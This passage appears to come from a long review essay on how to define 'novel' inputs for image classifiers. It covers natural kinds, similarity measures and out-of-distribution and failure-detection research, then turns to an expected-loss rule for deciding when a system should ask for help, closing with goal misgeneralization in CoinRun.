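Philosophers call groups like this *natural kinds*. In one of the best-known accounts, which Richard Boyd developed from the 1980s onwards, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For a species, the mechanisms include inheritance and interbreeding. No single property is essential, so a bird that has lost its feathers is still a bird, and the cluster's boundaries can be vague. On this view, {beagle, truck} deserves less weight than "dog" because knowing that something belongs to it lets us infer almost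 nothing else about that thing.

Goodman argues that our habits of prediction set the standard of similarity, not the other way round. Suppose someone measures a material at several temperatures and plots the results on a graph. Wherever the next point falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. The future will therefore always resemble the past in some respect, and a successful prediction depends on picking the right one.

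In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine tried to explain why those habits work as well as they do. Animals are born with a sense of which things are alike. Animals whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce, so the sense that survived fits the world fairly well. Quine also thought science corrects this sense. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists put it closer to the kangaroo.

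Quine's argument gives a reason to expect some agreement between perceived similarity and real kinds, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in any particular case. It applies best to the sorts of things our ancestors had to deal with.

Photographs provide some evidence of such bundles of features. When Vaze and colleagues clustered photographs of 200 bird species using DINOv2's features, without any labels, 67.6% of the pictures ended up in the right species, about 140 times the rate for random guessing. The figure was 29.4% for car models and 18.9% for aircraft. Manufacturers can paint one car model in many colours or sell nearly identical aircraft under different names, so fewer visible features go together. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ in other ways and DINOv2 may have trained on more pictures of birds.

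Biology best explains why these bundles of features exist. Related species inherited many of their features from common ancestors, whether or not anyone has drawn the evolutionary tree. If closely related species tend to look alike, a network trained only to tell species apart should also learn some of the tree's structure.

Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, tested this by training a network on 4.8 million pictures of 10,922 bird species. The labels named only the species, not the family or order. Sun then compared the vectors of weights that the network used to recognise each species. The average angle between two vectors was 90° for birds in general but about 69° for birds of the same family or order. When Sun joined the most similar species into a tree, 391 branches consisted mostly of one family, with 474 species out of place.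 Birds have only about 250 families, so the network must have split some of them across branches.

Many of the misplaced species resemble the birds the network placed them near. Tinamous are related to ostriches and emus, but the network put them among the pheasants and quails, which also have compact bodies and live on the ground. It grouped swallows with swifts, which also catch insects in flight.

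Other networks have recovered less of the evolutionary tree. In *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024), an image generator learned a separate vector for each species, but the distances between these vectors did not align with evolutionary distance. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) found that a network's features matched the tree only when the network had received the tree during training. Pictures of related species therefore contain information about their ancestry, but a network doesn't necessarily arrange its features to reflect it.

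### The level people prefer

If the world comes in bundles, people might also agree on how finely to divide it. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked people to list the attributes of things at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes for furniture, many for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. They also tended to name a picture of a kitchen chair "chair". Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the *basic level*. Members of a basic-level category have a lot in common, and the category still differs clearly from its neighbours.

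This is evidence that granularity is not arbitrary. A designer who lists "dog" and "chair" follows a division that most people find easy to use.

But the preferred level also depends on the person. Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be as fine as "maple" or "trout", but for the people they tested it was "tree" and "fish". In 1991, the psychologists James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor compared dog experts with bird experts and found that each group used finer names more often in its own field. A dog breeder thinks of a whippet first as a "whippet", so a system that accepts it as a familiar "dog" may seem to the breeder to have missed something.

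### How far appearance follows meaning

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) measured how closely visual similarity follows distance in WordNet, using more than nine million pictures in 14,791 categories. Their formula for distance in meaning uses the same quantities as Lin similarity, so it too depends on how many pictures the collection has of each category. By this measure, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish. They measured visual distance by comparing summaries of the edges in each part of a picture.

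Deselaers and Ferrari found that visual distance grew, on average, with semantic distance. When they cropped the pictures to show only the objects, visual distance levelled off at a semantic distance of about 20, beyond which all categories looked about equally different. For whole pictures, it kept growing, which they attribute to backgrounds, since animals and man-made objects appear in very different surroundings. A designer who grades novelty by such a formula may therefore be separating "far" from "very far" partly by the backgrounds.

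Pairs vary a lot around the average. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) compared every pair of classes in CIFAR-100 using five measures of meaning and five of appearance. They reported rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Measures of meaning with each other | 0.89 |
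| Measures of appearance with each other | 0.17 |
| Average appearance with average meaning | 0.23 |
| Average appearance with a baseline that knows only whether two classes are the same | 0.17 |
| Classes a network confuses with average meaning | 0.39 |

Similarity in meaning predicted similarity in appearance only slightly better than the baseline did. The five measures of appearance agreed little with one another, which is just as important. Four compare pixels or simple image summaries, and the fifth counts how often a network confuses two classes, so the experiment had no single definition of "looks similar". The measures of meaning agreed well, but they all used the same WordNet tree. Brust and Denzler found that meaning and appearance conflicted most when "forest" was paired with various animals, which are far from it in WordNet but often share a background of trees.

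Features from trained networks follow WordNet more closely. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) compared such features with nine WordNet measures for 1,000 ImageNet classes, and most correlations were between 0.4 and 0.6. Among the exceptions, soccer balls and football helmets are visually close but distant in WordNet, according to *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015). *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) describes another exception, a link between coral reefs and the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them.

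Networks trained on pictures also agree only partly with networks trained on text about which classes are near each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 14 DINO networks with 23 language models on 161 classes. Their lists of the ten nearest classes had an overlap score of 0.215, where 1 would mean identical lists.

Image classifiers agree much better about which classes are near each other. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used the class weights of ten ImageNet classifiers to measure the distances between classes. All ten had similar broad neighbourhoods, with birds near birds and weapons near weapons, but the order of close neighbours varied. They also cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes. As the distance between the object's class and the background's class grew, accuracy fell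 by 9 to 19 points in all 35 models tested.

When Bersch and colleagues measured the distance in WordNet or with CLIP's text features instead, the curves had a different shape. A researcher who used only WordNet could have reached a different conclusion from the same pictures and answers.

The agreement between the ten classifiers is evidence that their neighbourhoods aren't arbitrary, but they all learned the same 1,000 classes. Bersch and colleagues partly dealt with this by using features from networks trained without labels, including DINOv2, and accuracy fell in the same way. They still needed ImageNet's labels to find each class within those features, so the test doesn't entirely remove the label set's influence.

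### When biologists split a species

Biology is the hardest case for the claim that nearness lies entirely in the chosen categories, because ancestry doesn't depend on anyone's choice. But ancestry doesn't determine where one species ends and the next begins. Some biologists define a species as a population whose members can breed with each other, and others as a separate line of descent. These definitions can divide the same animals into species differently, and official checklists change as evidence and opinion change.

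One such change affects the ImageNet-1K class labeled "African elephant, Loxodonta africana". In March 2021, the International Union for Conservation of Nature assessed Africa's savanna and forest elephants as separate species for the first time for its Red List of threatened species, mainly because of genetic evidence. The savanna elephant kept the name *Loxodonta africana*, and the forest elephant is now *Loxodonta cyclotis*.

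A photograph of a forest elephant was familiar under the old checklist. Under the new one, its status depends on whether the designer follows the scientific or the English name in the label. The scientific name now excludes the forest elephant, which makes the photograph novel and one hop from a familiar class. The English name still fits, so Bitterwolf and colleagues would presumably count the photograph as familiar, as they did with the Sumatran orangutan.

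Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of African elephants, 100 of them forest elephants, and a detector accepts 95% of each kind. Under the old checklist, it makes 50 errors, all false alarms. If the designer follows the new scientific name, the same answers produce 140 errors, made up of 45 false alarms on savanna elephants and 95 wrongly accepted forest elephants.

Merging two species can make a novel class familiar. The dingo has its own class in ImageNet-1K, and WordNet places it under "wild dog", separately from domestic dogs. In 2019, one group of zoologists argued that the dingo belongs to the same species as the domestic dog, and another argued that it is a separate species. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's single "dog" class, a dingo could be familiar on the first view and novel on the second. More evidence about the dingo's ancestry might not settle the disagreement, because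 the two sides also disagree about how different a line of dogs must become to count as a separate species.

Bird checklists also change. The pictures in Sun's collection had species labels from one version of a world bird list, and Sun used a 2025 version to assign the species to families and orders. Four of the five families whose members looked most varied for the family's size had only recently been recognised from DNA. Such revisions make the tree a better record of ancestry but, at least in these families, a worse guide to appearance. Sun also found that the network couldn't distinguish some newly described or newly separated species, possibly because it had too few pictures of them.

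### People choose the cut-off

The elephants show that people can move a class boundary without any change in the animals or their ancestry. Measurements on ImageNet support this conclusion. Deselaers and Ferrari tried many cut-offs, each time treating all categories within a certain semantic distance as one class. For all but the largest distances, pictures within a class looked more alike on average than pictures from different classes. A designer can therefore draw classes broadly or finely and still get visually coherent groups, so visual similarity doesn't determine one correct cut-off.

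Nature has some sharp gaps. Every atom of gold has 79 protons and every atom of mercury has 80, with nothing in between. A gap like this is a good reason to draw a boundary there, and "chair" being at the basic level is a good reason to prefer it to "furniture" in a system for the general public. But the designer still has to decide whether the system should distinguish gold from mercury or only metals from everything else. People therefore choose the cut-off, though some choices suit a given use much better than others.

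### People choose the measure, which then fixes the order

People only partly choose the order of distances. A designer can decide whether to compare birds by ancestry or by appearance, but the resulting order depends on the birds themselves. The tinamou is closer to the ostrich than to the quail by ancestry, but probably closer to the quail by appearance, at least in Sun's network.

The designer has more control over a tree such as WordNet or the redrawn tieredImageNet, because adding a node can change how classes rank by hop distance. The designer therefore partly decides which classes count as near.

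The choice of measure also matters less for some comparisons than for others. A whippet is closer to a beagle than to a truck by ancestry, body shape, diet and almost any other measure a person would use. The ugly duckling theorem allows measures that reverse this, but they must give heavy weight to groups that are useless for predicting anything else. Reasonable measures disagree mostly about mimics, animals that share a way of life, and objects that people classify by function. Clevr-4 is an exception because it lacks, by design, the correlations that normally favour one order of nearness.

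### People do not choose the resemblances

The claim that people choose the resemblances themselves is the weakest of the three. Beagles and whippets had fur and four legs before anyone wrote a label set. Even the ugly duckling theorem counts properties that things already have, and leaves open how much each one should matter. DINOv2 sorted the Clevr-4 scenes by shape almost perfectly without ever receiving a word for "cube". This counts against an objection Goodman might make, that talk of properties is only a convenient way of talking about the words we apply to things.

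Nearness does not depend entirely on the chosen categories. Barkley and colleagues' detector measures how far a picture lies from a collection of training pictures without using any classes, so a picture can be near or far before anyone sorts the collection into categories. The distance still depends on which training pictures and features someone chooses.

But a detector can use only the resemblances that its features preserve, and those depend partly on the designer. For example, Long and colleagues' detectors did little better than chance at spotting new kinds of object when the network had learned only to name artistic styles.

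## Deciding when to ask for help by the cost of error

People who choose the cut-off between familiar and novel can base it on what goes wrong when a system handles an input without help. The simplest version is failure detection, in which a detector flags inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### Flagging mistakes instead of novel classes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the inputs that a classifier f gets right its *scope*:

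D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Everything else is *out of model scope*, and a detector should flag it.

The scope differs between classifiers, even if they share a label set. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes the same rule and compares two classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions. A standard network classified 36.2% of the images correctly, and a version of CLIP classified 60.6% correctly. Accepting every image would let through many mistakes from either classifier, while flagging every image would discard CLIP's correct answers, which are the majority.

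Under this rule, we also don't need to decide how much a picture must change before it counts as novel. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of these steps is an obvious boundary, but anyone with the correct labels can check which answers were wrong.

The new and old definitions give the same result for novel classes, because a classifier can't name a class that isn't on its list. They differ on familiar classes, where classifiers also make mistakes. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every novel input and nothing else. In at least half of their 18 tests with novel classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

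That share depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 familiar pictures, so it makes 500 errors. If we add 10,000 novel pictures, all of which the classifier gets wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If we add only 100, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

Even training pictures can be out of scope. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. They found that one simple detector caught slightly more errors (77% instead of 75%) when they left these pictures out of its examples of safe inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition to study how to choose a detector's threshold.

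*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also argues for testing detectors on a classifier's errors, but warns that a bad classifier can make its detector look good. Suppose one detector catches 60 of its classifier's 100 errors, while another catches 10 of its classifier's 30. The first catches a larger share but misses 40 errors, while the second misses 20. Jaeger and colleagues therefore measure the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. By this measure, the ConfidNet method lost its published advantage over a simple baseline on two datasets, because the baseline also made the classifier more accurate.

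### Inputs a model should not try to handle

A classifier can also be right by luck. In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues suggest a broader definition, in which a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". One of their examples is a game-playing system built for one environment, which should refuse to act in any other.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that a change in appearance can leave a question without a good answer even when the classes stay the same. If a photograph is so overexposed that nobody can see the dog in it, a classifier might still guess "dog". The error-based rule accepts that guess, while the broader definition lets a designer reject it.

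Researchers working on aircraft that land by camera have tried both approaches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the error-based definition, in which a model's scope covers the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, however confident the output is. This would catch lucky guesses, but it requires first identifying those features.

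### Whether the oldest score still does best

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that four studies of error detection, including the three above, all found that no modern detector beats maximum softmax probability. In their own tests, with ImageNet-OOD as the source of novel pictures, maximum softmax probability also did best, with an AUROC of 86.9% at separating correct answers from all others. The next best detector reached 84.8%, and the largest logit reached 84.1%.

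The largest logit had done slightly better when the task was to flag only novel classes. The two scores ranked the novel pictures almost identically, but the largest logit gave higher familiarity scores to familiar pictures that the classifier had mislabeled. This helps a detector that is supposed to accept every familiar picture, but makes it harder to catch the classifier's mistakes.

The findings were not unanimous even at the time. Guérin and colleagues found that ReAct, which limits unusually high values inside the network, improved maximum softmax probability at catching errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that ReAct did much worse than maximum softmax probability. Averly and Chao found maximum softmax probability best for mistakes on familiar classes, but saw "no definite winner" for novel ones. Jaeger and colleagues also make an exception for novel classes.

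Some of the comparisons may have understated the old score's performance. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, storing the probabilities more precisely raised the AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

More recent work mostly supports maximum softmax probability as a default, with exceptions:

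- *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect novel classes were generally poor at detecting errors.
- *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* finds that the ranking of detectors changes with the network's features and with how far the new images are from the familiar ones.
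- *VOLTA* (2026) describes a score called SIRC, which adds other information to the softmax probability, as consistently matching or beating it. The comparison concerns separating novel inputs from correctly classified ones, so it doesn't cover mistakes on familiar classes.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each picture slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and measured how much the classifier's answer and confidence changed. On ordinary pictures, the resulting score was worse than maximum softmax probability at catching errors in every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

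The result reversed for pictures deliberately altered to fool the classifier. The consistency score separated these pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 83%. Maximum softmax probability reached only 37%, because the classifier was usually more confident about the altered pictures. The consistency score also helped with some kinds of image noise, but not with other kinds of change.

### An unseen husky called "dog"

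All these tests compare the classifier's answer with a correct one, so someone still has to decide how detailed the correct answer must be. Calling an unseen husky "dog" is correct if the labels are "dog" and "vehicle" but wrong if the labels are dog breeds.

Counting errors can reveal failures that the label set alone would miss. Jaeger and colleagues trained a network on broad classes and tested it on kinds of object within those classes that it had never seen. None of these objects is novel according to the label set, but with maximum softmax probability as the score, the averaged error rate among accepted inputs rose from 0.8% on familiar kinds to 17.5% on unseen ones. A detector that accepts everything covered by a broad label would accept all the objects the network misclassified.

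But a count of errors treats a husky labelled "beagle" the same as a husky labelled "truck". A designer who wants to distinguish them has to state a *loss*, a number for how bad each answer is in each case. Here is one possible set of losses when the photograph shows a husky:

| Answer | Loss for a register of dog breeds | Loss for a car deciding whether to brake |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| beagle | 5 | 0 |
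| truck, parked off the road | 5 | 1,000 |

A dog register records each dog's breed, so labeling a husky "dog" has a small loss even though the label is true. A self-driving car brakes for any dog, so confusing two breeds has no loss, but mistaking the husky for a parked truck could kill the dog.

### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of asking

Once the losses are known, decision theory gives a rule for when to ask. For an input x, the expected loss of an action a is

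R(a | x) = Σ P(y | x) × L(a, y),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world y, P(y | x) is the probability of each, and L(a, y) is the loss from taking action a in that state. Suppose asking costs c, including the delay and any mistakes the expert might make. The system should find the action with the lowest expected loss and ask if even that loss is greater than c.

If an action either succeeds at no loss or fails with a loss of L, its expected loss is the probability of failure times L. When that action is the best one available, the system should ask for help if the probability of failure is above c/L, where c is the loss from asking.

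An unfamiliar species of mushroom in a familiar genus and an unfamiliar breed of dog in front of a moving car are both inputs one hop from a familiar class. Suppose the mushroom picker can only eat the mushroom or ask for help, and the car can only brake or ask for help.

| | Mushroom | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Hop distance | 1 | 1 |
| Action without asking | eat it | brake |
| Probability that the action is wrong | 3% | 0.01% |
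| Loss if it is wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | 30 | 0.1 |
| Cost of asking | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | ask | brake |

The break-even probability is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The mushroom's probability is 30 times that and the dog's is a tenth of it, so hop distance alone can't determine when to ask for help.

Adding another action can change the decision. Suppose the picker can also throw the mushroom away, with a loss of 5 if it was edible. Throwing it away has an expected loss of 0.97 × 5 = 4.85, which is lower than for eating it but higher than for asking. If the loss for throwing away an edible mushroom is only 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.49 and the picker should throw it away without asking.

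The rule also helps explain why maximum softmax probability is good at catching errors. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right one a loss of 0, the expected loss of the top answer is one minus its probability. If asking has a loss of c, the system should ask whenever the top probability is below 1 − c, which is a threshold on maximum softmax probability. In 1957, C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters.

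A single confidence threshold can lead to the wrong decision when some errors do more harm than others. With a threshold of 90%, a detector accepts a mushroom that the classifier rates 97% likely to be edible, although a 3% chance that it isn't edible is too high to risk eating it. The same detector flags a dog for help when the classifier splits its probability among several breeds and gives the top one only 40%, although the car should brake for any breed.

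### When the probabilities are unreliable

The most serious objection is that the rule depends on probabilities, and a classifier's probabilities are least reliable on the new inputs where it most needs help. Softmax, for example, divides all the probability among the listed classes and leaves none for an unlisted mushroom. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that changes in appearance make it much harder to separate a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, even within familiar classes.

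One reply is that the decision needs only a rough estimate. The picker should ask for help if the probability of poison is 0.2%, 3% or 50%, because all three are above the 0.1% threshold. A designer can also use a deliberately pessimistic estimate, but the system will then ask for help more often.

A novelty detector can supply part of the risk estimate. Suppose its score indicates a 50% chance that the mushroom belongs to an unlisted species. If unlisted species in that genus are poisonous 5.9% of the time, and the risk from a listed species is 0.1%, the total risk is 0.5 × 5.9% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 3%. The detector's score can change the decision by changing this total.

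Designers can also correct some causes of error in the probabilities. In Kalita and Singh's tests, models for retinal scans gave many wrong answers that stayed the same when the picture changed slightly, partly because the classes had different proportions in the training and test data. Adjusting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the models' consistency and their accuracy.

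These replies work less well when the possible loss is very large. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without an error. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the rate would have to be below 0.0001%, which would take about three million tests to show. The tests also have to resemble the inputs the system will receive, and a designer can't guarantee that for inputs nobody has anticipated.

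### When the losses are unknown or differ between tasks

A second objection is that designers often don't know the losses, or that the losses change. But a designer who chooses any threshold is already assuming something about them. If all errors are equally bad and the probabilities are accurate, asking whenever the top probability is below 90% treats an error as ten times as bad as asking. Stating the ratio at least lets other people challenge it. If the losses change, the designer can update the ratio without retraining the classifier, provided the classifier already distinguishes what matters.

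One detector may serve many tasks, but only if its probabilities cover the distinctions each task needs. A photo album and a mushroom picker could share a classifier and apply different thresholds to its probabilities. For the album, a mistake might carry a loss of 1, so a 3% chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.03 and asking for help isn't worthwhile. But if the classifier only estimates whether a picture shows a mushroom, the picker can't use it to find the probability that the mushroom is poisonous.

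With a test based on the label set, researchers can publish a set of novel classes such as ImageNet-OOD without knowing how anyone will use a detector. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also point out that some users want to find novel classes so they can collect data or teach a system new categories. A biologist looking for undescribed insects, for example, wants the detector to flag every one. The expected-loss rule can include this by assigning a loss to each missed insect, but the label set then determines which insects count as missed.

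### Categories that stop fitting their purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, describes an imaginary factory in his 2008 essay "Disguised Queries". The factory sorts blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Bleggs usually contain the metal vanadium, and rubes usually contain palladium. Most bleggs also glow in the dark.

A few blue eggs contain palladium. A worker who wants to recover the metal should put these eggs with the rubes, but one who wants to know whether they will glow should treat them as bleggs. Yudkowsky argues that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions. A worker who already knows which metal an object contains and whether it glows doesn't need the name for either decision.

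Asking whether an unseen husky belongs to a familiar class can likewise stand in for asking whether the car should brake or whether the register can record the breed, and those two questions can have different answers. Categories are still useful under Yudkowsky's argument. The factory sorts by colour and shape because those properties usually predict the metal, and natural kinds are useful for the same reason. A category misleads only when an object has some of the properties that normally occur together but lacks others.

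The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering", in his 2020 essay of that name, for cases where concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. An AI system might learn the goal of collecting bleggs when all blue eggs contain vanadium, then encounter blue eggs that contain palladium. Its training examples don't determine whether it should collect them. The expected-loss rule can't determine this either, because the loss is now unclear. The system therefore has a reason to ask a person what the goal was for, even if it can identify the eggs perfectly.

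### Agents that learn when to consult an expert

Danesh and colleagues' 2025 experiments with games and robot tasks come close to the expected-loss rule, where the penalty for using the expert's help serves as the cost of asking. But the researchers set each agent's threshold for asking for help using training tasks, and a confidence level that indicates trouble in those tasks may not indicate it in a new environment.

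Plaut and colleagues' 2025 proof relies on distance instead of the agent's confidence, so the designer must choose a distance measure under which nearby situations call for similar actions. Two dog breeds are then close for a car that should brake for either, but an edible mushroom is far from a poisonous one that looks the same.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows how an agent can fail to ask for help in time. The experiment used a game called CoinRun, in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so running to the end works just as well as looking for the coin. In the test, the coin is somewhere else.

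Asking for help improved the agent's performance, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin. Training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, much as the label "dog" doesn't require a network to distinguish breeds. An estimate of expected loss based on that internal state would leave out the coin too, so the agent would run past it without asking.
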